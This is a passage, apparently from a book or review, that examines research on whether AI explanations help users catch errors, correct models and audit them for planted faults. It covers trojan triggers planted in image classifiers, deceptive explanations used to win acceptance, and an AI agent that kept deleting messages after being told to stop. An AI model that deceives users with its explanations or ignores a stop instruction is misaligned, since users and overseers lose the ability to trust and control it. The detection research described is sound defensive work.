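In the puzzles, people given written explanations recovered from fewer than half as many errors as people given probabilities. An earlier version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded that explanations substantially reduced error recovery and that probabilities gave significantly better results. The current version reports that these differences were not statistically significant. It concludes that no form of support is best for every task and that designers should choose one based on the task and the available evidence.

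The study's design better supports the more cautious conclusion. The written explanations and the probabilities came from different models, and the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on exactly six. The groups therefore worked on different sets of puzzles as well as seeing different information. With 20 people in each group, even a large gap could be due to chance.

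The LSAT result is the best evidence so far that a written explanation can help people catch errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual puzzles, where participants have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The prompts may also have mattered. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every LSAT answer option, which may have helped participants compare the options. However, the paper reports the same test statistic for LSAT accuracy and error recovery, which is odd for two different measures, so at least one of the figures may be wrong.

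Another LSAT experiment, in which the language model was equally likely to be right or wrong, was less encouraging. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) found that the model's help made people 10% more accurate, but still 4% less accurate than the model alone.

Even the good result depends on the AI being fairly weak. Suppose the AI was right 95% of the time, and participants still agreed with it in 89.2% of the cases where it was right and recovered from its error in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Their accuracy would be 0.95 × 89.2% + 0.05 × 47.5% = 87%, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. At these rates, participants would match the AI's accuracy when it was right about 81% of the time. However, people might behave differently with a more accurate AI.

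One way to keep people from changing the AI's correct answers to wrong ones is to involve them only when the AI is unsure. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues considered a rule that accepts the AI's answer when its most probable option leads the second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise uses the participant's answer. They calculated that this rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, using answers from the group that had seen probabilities. They have not tested it on new people. It would probably do worse on the LSAT questions, where the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

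### Problems that users cannot solve themselves

Users often ask language models about things they cannot check. Palod and colleagues recreated this situation with 125 people who had finished high school. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI was right on four of them, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

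The answers and traces came from the model DeepSeek R1. Other models wrote the summaries and the justifications. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
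| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's figures support a weaker conclusion than the claim in its abstract that traces and justifications make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. People who saw the trace accepted far more right answers than those who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They judged answers correctly as often as people who saw both sides. Only the one-sided argument raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted, by about four percentage points.

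The introduction also states that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but the group that saw only the answer did worst on that measure, at 47.3%. The results section reports no significance tests. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, even if every judgement were independent. The group that saw both sides and the group that saw only the answer differed by about seven points in how often they accepted wrong answers. Two-sided arguments may well reduce the acceptance of wrong answers, but this experiment is too small to show that they do.

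Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it after the AI had answered. The trace came last, at 56.5%. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). They may therefore have treated a confusing trace as a reason to doubt the answer. If so, a developer who replaces the trace with a tidy summary could remove a useful clue.

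Participants' knowledge also seemed to matter. Those who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged correctly 64.0% of the time when they saw both sides and 47.4% when they saw only the answer. Those who said they already knew the answer did better without any explanation (80.0%) than with both sides (61.5%). These subgroups are small, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who knows the answer doesn't need the arguments and can be distracted by them.

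### Persuasive wording, sources and contradictions

If fluent explanations mislead people by being persuasive, more persuasive ones should mislead them more. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and all but one group also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers recorded in advance that they expected accuracy to fall and reliance to rise as the explanations became more persuasive.

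Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Unexpectedly, the increase was smaller with the extremely persuasive version, perhaps because some participants found its exaggerated language off-putting. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve even though the AI was right about seven times out of ten.

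Even neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often. This result matters more to a bank than the one for persuasive explanations, which few banks would show their officers. The officers might also have a harder task than the participants, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, while the participants found out after each one.

The explanations in this experiment supported the model's actual prediction, but someone could also instruct a model to write misleading ones. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A supplier could therefore use deceptive explanations to get officers to accept its model's output more often, without improving the model.

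An explanation's content may matter more than its style. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had people answer general knowledge questions with help from a language model. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

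Sources and contradictions both give the reader something to check. The officer can open a source, and can notice that an explanation calls a debt "outstanding" in one line and "settled" in another. Designers can add sources deliberately, for example by linking each statement about an applicant to the page of her file that it came from, although a link would not reveal a clerical error in the file itself. They cannot rely on contradictions to reveal errors, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

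### Arguments for and against

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against several options but recommends none of them. People then have to weigh the options themselves instead of deciding whether to accept the AI's choice. This differs from the two-sided explanations in the exam experiment, where participants still saw the AI's answer.

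*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on users reporting illegal posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to explain why the content is illegal. Most do not know the law well enough to do this. The researchers built an imitation social media site, recruited 489 people in Germany and analysed data from 450 of them. Each participant saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the part of German law that an illegal post broke.

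One group reported posts without AI. A second group saw a single suggested law with a short justification. The third group saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected. For both AI groups, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the second group saw the wrong law highlighted, and the third group saw stronger arguments for that law than for the others.

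| | Single suggestion with justification | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people given arguments on both sides were right far more often than people given a single suggestion, and the difference was much too large to be due to chance. The advantage was greatest when the wrong law was close to the right one, such as when the AI suggested incitement to crime instead of hate speech. It was smaller when the wrong law was irrelevant, because people given a single suggestion were already better at spotting that kind of mistake.

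The loss of 4.7 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right could be real or due to chance. If it is real, arguments on both sides would produce more correct choices overall than a single suggestion only if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. A bank might still prefer arguments on both sides for a more accurate model if a wrongful refusal did much more harm than a slow decision.

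The experiment does not show which part of the design helped. People may have benefited from the arguments, or only from not seeing a wrong answer already highlighted. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two AI groups with each other but not with that of people who worked alone, so the main results also do not show whether the arguments were better than no AI.

Although choices improved, two trained raters found no reliable difference in quality between the explanations that the three groups wrote for their reports. The results do not support the abstract's claim that a single suggestion can make users' explanations worse than those written without help. People also did not become more measured about what should happen to a post. When the AI pointed to a law that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of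 those who saw a single suggestion, though this difference was not significant.

A bank could use the same design by having a language model argue both for approving an applicant and for refusing her, without recommending either. Whether this would help the officer depends on how good the arguments are. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer consisted mostly of mistakes that someone might make with such a problem, such as forgetting to halve a result. A reader who didn't know calculus could not tell that the solution contained none of them.

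The argument that a loan should be approved because "the applicant's circumstances may have changed" gives a loan officer little to act on. "The lender last updated the record of the applicant's $1,000 debt four months ago" is more useful, because the officer could then ask the applicant whether she has paid it since.

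## Whether users who find a fault can correct it

Suppose the loan officer phones the applicant, learns that she has paid the debt, and approves the loan. That settles her case, but the model will treat the next outdated debt the same way. To prevent this, someone has to change the data, the model or its instructions, and most explanations offer no way to do so. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, notes that static explanations, which users can only view, are still the most common kind.

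### What a correction changes

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most explanation methods have no "well-defined object of control". The methods reveal something about a model, but their designers do not specify which part of the system people can change, who may change it, or how the change will spread. For example, a developer might want to alter the training data, while a credit expert might want to impose a rule but have no authority to retrain the model. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents had difficulty fitting explanations into their workflows.

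Suppose the bank's screen shows "high debt 0.35" and lets the officer drag the number down to zero. The officer could mean that this applicant's debt record is wrong, that debts should count for less in general, or that the model should ignore debt records that nobody has updated for months. The first correction affects one file, the second every applicant with debts, and the third only those with old records. The bank has to ask the officer which one is right, because all three would lead to the same change on the screen.

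*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey, separates systems whose users can only inspect explanations from those whose users can correct them. In its examples of the second kind, users can relabel a case, change the weight of an input, or add a constraint to a verbal explanation.

### Editing the words a classifier uses

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested one such system, EluciDebug, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a method that estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder, multiplies these probabilities for the words in a message, and accounts for how many messages each folder holds. A bar chart explains the classifier by showing every word it uses, and users can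 correct the classifier in the same chart by adding words, removing them, or dragging a bar to make a word count for more or less.

The probability of a word appearing in a folder is:

(*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

*F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally one, which users change by dragging a bar. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses.

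Suppose the classifier uses 100 words, which occur 400 times in total in the hockey folder, and "Stanley" occurs once. With one imaginary occurrence added for each word, the probability of "Stanley" is 2/500, or 0.4%. If a user raises its imaginary occurrences from one to nine, the probability becomes 10/508, or about 2%. If the folder later grew to ten times its size with the same mix of words, the probability would fall to 19/4,108, or about 0.5%, and most of the correction would be lost. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the imaginary occurrences in proportion to the folder's growth, which keeps the probability at about 2%. Kulesza and colleagues consider this important because people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to disregard it, as an earlier study of learning thermostats found.

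Seventy-seven people, none with more than introductory programming experience, had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with only ten labelled messages. One group had the full program, and the other could only label messages and saw no explanations.

| | Labels only | Explanations, word controls and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 182 | 47 |
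| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.16 points | 0.34 points |
| Final F1, short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1, as before, but the gains per action are in hundredths. People with the full program understood the classifier 52% better and improved it about twice as much with each action, without reporting a heavier workload. But in the last row, where the classifier could use every word, the group that only labelled messages ended up with the better classifier, because they had labelled almost four times as many.

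The comparison on the short word list is also uneven, because the labels-only group's classifiers used ten words that the program chose, while the other group's used about 36 on average. The length of the list was probably not the main reason for the difference, since choosing up to 50 words automatically barely improved accuracy in the researchers' tests.

Word controls therefore help most when labelled examples are scarce, such as when a bank has few completed loans to learn from. An expert who knows that debt records are often out of date could tell the model so immediately.

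People with the full program also understood some parts of the classifier better than others. They scored 6.8 out of 8 on questions about words that influenced the classifier for no obvious reason, compared with 2.8 for the other group. The same people scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about folder size, although the program explained its effect too. Someone who doesn't understand how folder size affects the classifier may blame a word for a mistake that folder size caused.

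### Marking inputs that should not count

A neural network can have millions of weights, and a user could not edit them one at a time. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) instead let people mark inputs that should not affect the output. Training then minimises:

−Σ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)/∂*x*ₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers. In it, *y*ₙₖ is 1 if case *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The second term penalises reliance on irrelevant inputs. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked input *j* as irrelevant to case *n* and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much the network's outputs would change if that input, *x*ₙⱼ, changed slightly. The third term keeps the network's weights, θᵢ, small. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂.

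The penalty discourages the network from using a marked input but does not forbid it, because people may mark inputs imprecisely. People do not have to mark every case. In one small test with coloured images, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one valid rule to another. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

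The main test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same kind of network achieved on digits without squares. Ross and colleagues knew what to mark because they had added the squares themselves, whereas a bank's staff would first have to discover the problem.

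When nobody knows which inputs are misleading, they suggest training a series of networks. Each new network is penalized for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones, and an expert then chooses among them. On the digits, the second network in the series was already as accurate as one trained without squares. Picking the model with the best reasons is easier for the user than specifying those reasons, but it still requires knowledge of the subject.

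*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes CAIPI, a method that works with any type of model. The program shows a user a case, the model's predicted label and a LIME explanation. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. The program then makes copies of the case in which the marked part varies and the label stays the same, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. For example, if a loan officer marked the postcode as irrelevant, the program would add copies of the file with other postcodes and the same outcome.

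Teso and Kersting tested such corrections on pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. However, they used a program in place of a real user and assumed its corrections were always right and complete. The dataset contained 70,000 pictures, far more than a person would be likely to check.

In a separate study, seventeen students watched a system learn to classify small images and then judged whether it had found the right rule. Without explanations, 35% thought it had. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they kept highlighting the wrong ones. The system's predictions were the same in all three cases, so the explanations probably helped the students notice a fault. However, the students made no corrections, so the study did not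 test whether they could have repaired the fault.

### Replacing a concept or changing a curve

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, make a different part of the model correctable. They have the form:

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *g* scores the input *x* on concepts that people have named, and *f* predicts the outcome *y* from those scores alone. A user who sees a wrong score can replace it and run *f* again.

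Suppose a bank's model reads an applicant's letters and bank statements and scores three concepts from 0 to 1. It then calculates the log-odds of default as −2 + 1.5 × unpaid debt + 1 × missed payment − 1 × stable job.

| Concept | Score from the model | Score after the officer's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debt | 0.9 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stable job | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-odds of default | −1.35 | −2.70 |
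| Risk of default | 21% | 6% |

If the bank lends at any risk below 10%, the correction reverses the refusal. The officer needs to know whether the applicant has an unpaid debt, but not how *g* reads documents. The correction applies only to this applicant's case, though. If *g* misread a letter confirming that she had paid, it will probably misread similar letters from other applicants until a developer retrains it.

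Editing an additive model changes the rule for everyone. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a tool that lets people reshape a model's curves on screen. The developers who changed the asthma term in the pneumonia model by hand made the same kind of correction. The possible corrections depend on the terms in the model. A credit expert who wants old debt records to count for less needs a pair term for debt and the age of the record. Without that term, the expert can only reduce the effect of all debts, including those that borrowers still owe.

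### Whether people need an explanation to make corrections

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, an overview by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), presents explanations as a way to give users control, because people who understand a model can give it feedback. Kulesza and colleagues' experiment fits this view but does not isolate the effect of explanations, since one group had both explanations and word controls and the other had neither.

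In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback independently in two online experiments, each with 180 people, again using emails about hockey and baseball. Participants reviewed a classifier's labels for 20 emails, and half the participants also saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Depending on their group, participants gave no feedback, corrected or confirmed each label, or named three words that should matter. The classifier was right about 76% of the time in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

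With the weaker classifier, people who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted it less, while people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more. The paper concludes that explaining a poor model without allowing feedback is especially frustrating. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback had both disadvantages, but the experiment found no significant evidence that explanations increased frustration more for them than for people who could give feedback. Their comments suggest they disliked the classifier's mistakes, which the explanations made more obvious. With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration.

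After the first experiment, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the classifier. Corrected labels raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6% on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. These gains differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen explanations and people who had not. About three-quarters of the words people suggested were not among the three the classifier relied on most. Participants already knew which words suggest hockey, so they could teach the classifier without knowing what it had learned.

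This weakens the case that people must understand a model before they can improve it, at least when they know the subject well. A loan officer could likewise report that old debt records are unreliable without seeing any attributions. Explanations should matter more when the fault is something nobody would guess, such as a grey square in the corner of an image. The explanations might also have been more useful if the experiment had let people see the effect of each correction before making the next, as EluciDebug does.

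Many participants also expected the classifier to improve without feedback. Among those who gave none in the first experiment, 53% thought that it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. Some believed that it would learn from its own mistakes. Only 13% of this group correctly explained that it would not improve because it had nothing to learn from. A bank officer with the same belief might override a refusal and assume that the model had learned from the override. The bank should therefore show officers whether an override changes only the current case or is also added to the model's training data.

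### Corrections that do harm

A correction can fail because a concept score also contains information about something other than the concept. Suppose a developer trains *f* and *g* together, and postcodes help to predict default. The training might produce unpaid-debt scores of 0.9 in one area and 0.7 in another for applicants with identical debts. The score then carries hidden information about where people live, which researchers call concept leakage. If an officer replaces an applicant's 0.7 with 1 because the debt is real, her predicted risk changes partly because the officer has erased the information about her postcode, although the screen would show only a correction to her debt.

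Developers can reduce leakage by forcing every concept to be a plain yes or no, since a yes or no can hold much less hidden information than a decimal. This may make the model less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters. Developers can add the missing concept, but then someone has to define it and label examples.

Corrections can also damage sound behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that this can happen when nobody has specified which changes are feasible and authorised. In Ross and colleagues' test with coloured images, penalising one of two valid rules made the network less accurate until it had enough examples to learn the other. When they set the penalty's weight, λ₁, far too high, the network did no better than guessing. A correction may also have almost no effect. One classifier that Teso and Kersting tried barely responded because it could fit all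 the corrected examples and still use the rule that the corrections were meant to remove.

Testing a model before and after each correction can mislead if the test data contain the same fault. The network that relied on grey squares was more accurate on its training images (99.6%) than the network trained on digits without squares (98%). Ross and colleagues therefore advise against choosing λ₁ by accuracy on data with the same misleading pattern. If a bank's old records wrongly list paid-off debts, a model that handles those debts correctly could look worse when the bank tests it on them. To test the correction, the bank needs a sample of files that someone has checked by hand.

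Users' corrections can also be wrong. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier systems in which people's feedback made predictions worse, so they gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button. The program also marks every message whose predicted folder has just changed. Undo helps only if the user realises that a correction was a mistake, and the markers don't show whether a changed prediction has improved.

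Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to corrections from people who may be unreliable. This conflicts with Kulesza and colleagues' principle that a system should always honour its users' feedback. That principle suits someone's own email program, where a message belongs in whichever folder that person wants and a mistake affects nobody else. Weighting corrections suits a bank's model better, because the model affects every applicant and whether a borrower repays does not depend on what an officer thinks. Officers may also contradict one another, as the university tutors did when they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations.

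A bank could treat officers' corrections as proposals. An officer would override the refusal immediately and report that the debt record was out of date. A developer would look for the same error in other files, try a change on the checked sample, and tell the officer what happened. This takes longer than dragging a bar, but it prevents one officer's misunderstanding from changing everyone's score. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly recommend giving each kind of user controls that match their role and authority.

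### What users of a language model can correct

A person using a chatbot usually cannot change the model's weights. They can change the text that the model reads before it answers, and sometimes a few settings:

| Control | What it changes | How far the change spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a conversation | The text the model reads next | Usually the rest of that conversation |
| Standing instructions and saved memories | Text that the product adds to later conversations | That user's conversations, when the product includes the text |
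| Preference settings | Features such as tone or length | That user's conversations |
| Rating a reply | A record that the developer may use in training | Possibly every user, after the developer updates the model |
| Adjusting internal features | The strength of patterns inside the model | Every reply for which the adjustment is on |

Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan files, and it keeps describing paid-off debts as outstanding. An officer can type "Describe any debt record older than three months as unconfirmed". Typing an instruction is far easier than marking inputs or editing curves, and it states the exception precisely. But the model may not follow the instruction every time, just as an AI agent went on deleting messages after its user told it to stop. Other officers would still get the same faulty summaries unless the bank added the instruction for everyone.

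Saved memories are easier to correct when the product lets users read and delete them. If a chatbot has stored "works night shifts" about someone who has changed jobs, they can delete the entry and know it was the right one. They know less about the entry's effects, because the product may include different memories in different conversations. They can check by starting a new conversation and asking a question whose answer depended on the old entry.

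The model's explanation can also lead the user to correct the wrong fault, because it may not give the real reason for the output. If a model recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's short employment as the reason, an officer might tell it to ignore employment. The next reply could leave out employment and still recommend refusal. Before writing the instruction, the officer could check the reason by changing the employment dates on a copy of the file and running the model again.

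Some interfaces could let users adjust patterns inside the model, such as those that sparse autoencoders find. A slider labelled "caution about debt" would be easy to use, but the label is somebody's interpretation of the pattern, which may also be active in other contexts. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite research in which explanations based on sparse autoencoders were inadequate for steering models and did worse than simpler methods. A slider would therefore need the same testing as a written instruction, and for now the instruction is probably the better choice.

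An organisation can test an instruction much more thoroughly than an individual can. The bank could run the summariser on several hundred old files with and without the new sentence about unconfirmed debts, and have someone read the summaries that changed. That would show whether the model follows the instruction reliably, and whether it also calls debts unconfirmed even when the lender updated the record last week.

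## Whether explanations let experts audit a system

The bank could test its instruction about unconfirmed debts on old files because someone had already noticed the fault. Auditors, who may be the bank's own developers or outsiders, usually start without that knowledge. They have to search many cases for a fault that nobody has described, on behalf of applicants who cannot search for themselves.

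### Looking for an unknown fault

A loan officer who checks one refusal wants to know whether that output is right. An auditor wants to know whether the model has any serious fault, which cases it affects and what causes it. Explanations of single outputs are a slow way to find out. Suppose again that one file in 1,000 lists a debt that the borrower has paid off. An auditor who reads the explanations for *n* randomly chosen files will come across at least one affected file with probability

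1 − 0.999ⁿ

An auditor who reads 100 files has about a 10% chance of seeing an affected one, and would have to read about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, the explanation for the affected file would not show that the debt record was wrong.

The search is much easier for an auditor who already suspects old debt records. They can find every refusal that involves one and ask the lenders whether the debt still exists. An explanation therefore helps an audit if it leads the auditor to suspect the right thing.

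To test whether explanations let experts audit a system, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can tell who found it.

### Planted faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds well enough to sort pictures of empty sky and empty forest into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy. Feature attributions revealed this fault by highlighting the background instead of the animal.

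Attributions were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The team flipped the labels on 10% of the training pictures in an ordinary set of bird and dog pictures. For each affected picture, they compared the attributions from a network that had learned the wrong label with those from one that had learned the right label. Their similarity scores were between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. This makes sense, since the dog's pixels matter whether the network has learned to label it a dog or a bird.

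The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. They saw each classifier's predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier, depending on the attribution method, and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most people noticed that the attributions for the classifier that relied on the background highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. An auditor of loan decisions can't spot wrong refusals this way, because a refusal doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

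People in that experiment could see the misleading background in the pictures they examined. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, after adding a hospital's tag to every X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The team counted a network as relying on a cue if adding that cue to other X-rays made the network assign more than 85% of them to the associated age group.

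Attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the X-ray, but an auditor who examined only untagged X-rays would get no clear warning. The methods did not reliably reveal the blur, even when the team tested for it. They also highlighted the tag when the team showed a tagged X-ray to a network that did not rely on tags, a false alarm that could lead a developer to try to fix a sound model.

For the same paper, 200 people rated classifiers of dog breeds, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group which misleading cues a classifier might be using and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on such a cue:

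| What participants saw | Without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attributions | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious than predictions alone, but a rating of 3 is neutral. Only people who had both the hint and the concept scores leaned towards rejecting the faulty classifiers. Concept scores measure how much an idea chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a prediction, so they help only if the user thinks of the right idea first. People who saw influential training pictures also gave sound classifiers a 3, so the pictures did not help them tell sound classifiers from faulty ones.

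Not everyone accepts the negative conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanation methods detect unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that an explanation method that scored better on the paper's faithfulness tests was also better at revealing a planted cue. Developers can therefore improve their chances of finding such cues by testing methods before choosing one. But the researchers in that experiment already knew the cue, and an auditor who didn't would still have to recognise it as a fault.

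### Finding triggers that are missing from the data

Some faults appear only with inputs that the auditor doesn't have. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such faults, called trojans, in an image classifier. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the classifier label the picture a bullfrog, and a fork could make it label a picture a cicada. The classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little sign of the trojans.

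The team first gave 16 attribution methods a picture containing the trigger, which auditors would rarely have. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. The team then tried nine methods that don't need such a picture, because they generate or search for image patches that push the classifier towards a chosen label. If the patches that produce "bullfrog" look like yellow smiling faces, a person can guess the trigger.

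For each method, 100 people saw its images and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods did clearly better than that, but no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. None worked for triggers that changed the style of a whole picture, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best results, though the improvement could be due to chance.

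The task was also easier than a real audit because the researchers chose the label to investigate and participants had a list of possible answers. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which could make the triggers easier to find than natural faults. They observe that interpretability tools have revealed comparatively few previously unknown faults.

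### Data scientists who trusted the charts

The people in these experiments could not examine the training data, and many had little experience of machine learning. Data scientists who can examine the data might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model with its graphs, and five used SHAP to explain an opaque model.

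The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners, so that the predicted chance of a high income jumped at exactly that age. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem, and only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

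The pneumonia case, in which experts found faults by reading an additive model's graphs, may therefore be a poor guide to how well other readers do. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Practitioners still choose tools partly for their popularity. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they had picked an explanation method because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it.

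Kaur's team then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw normal charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but few mentioned a specific suspicion. Ratings of whether the model was ready for use did not differ reliably between the groups, and about two-thirds of all participants considered it ready. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

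People read the additive model's graphs more accurately than the SHAP charts and found the graphs less tiring. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, but the two tools described different models, and one of the researchers, Caruana, helped develop additive models of this type.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Feature attributions are harder to use on a language model, where the inputs are words and a fault may be a tendency that shows up across thousands of conversations. Researchers have therefore tried to examine what happens inside the model, which produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. One number rarely corresponds to one idea, because the model represents many more ideas than it has numbers and so combines the same numbers in different ways.

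A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. If *a* is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

*â* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, *d*ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, scaled to length 1, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, which is never negative. In a common version, training minimises

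|*a* − *â*|² + λ × Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a model had only two activations, *b* was zero, and the autoencoder had learned three patterns: debt (1, 0), illness (0, 1) and moving house (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activations (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 of debt plus 1.6 of illness, with a total strength of 2.8, or as 2 of moving house. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty because its total strength is only 2. A real autoencoder does this with thousands of activations and far more features.

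A person or another language model suggests a label for each of the autoencoder's features after reading the passages in which it is strongest, and the label may be wrong or too narrow. Unlike concept scores, this method doesn't require anyone to choose the ideas in advance. An auditor could notice a feature about government regulation during conversations on other subjects and ask why it was there.

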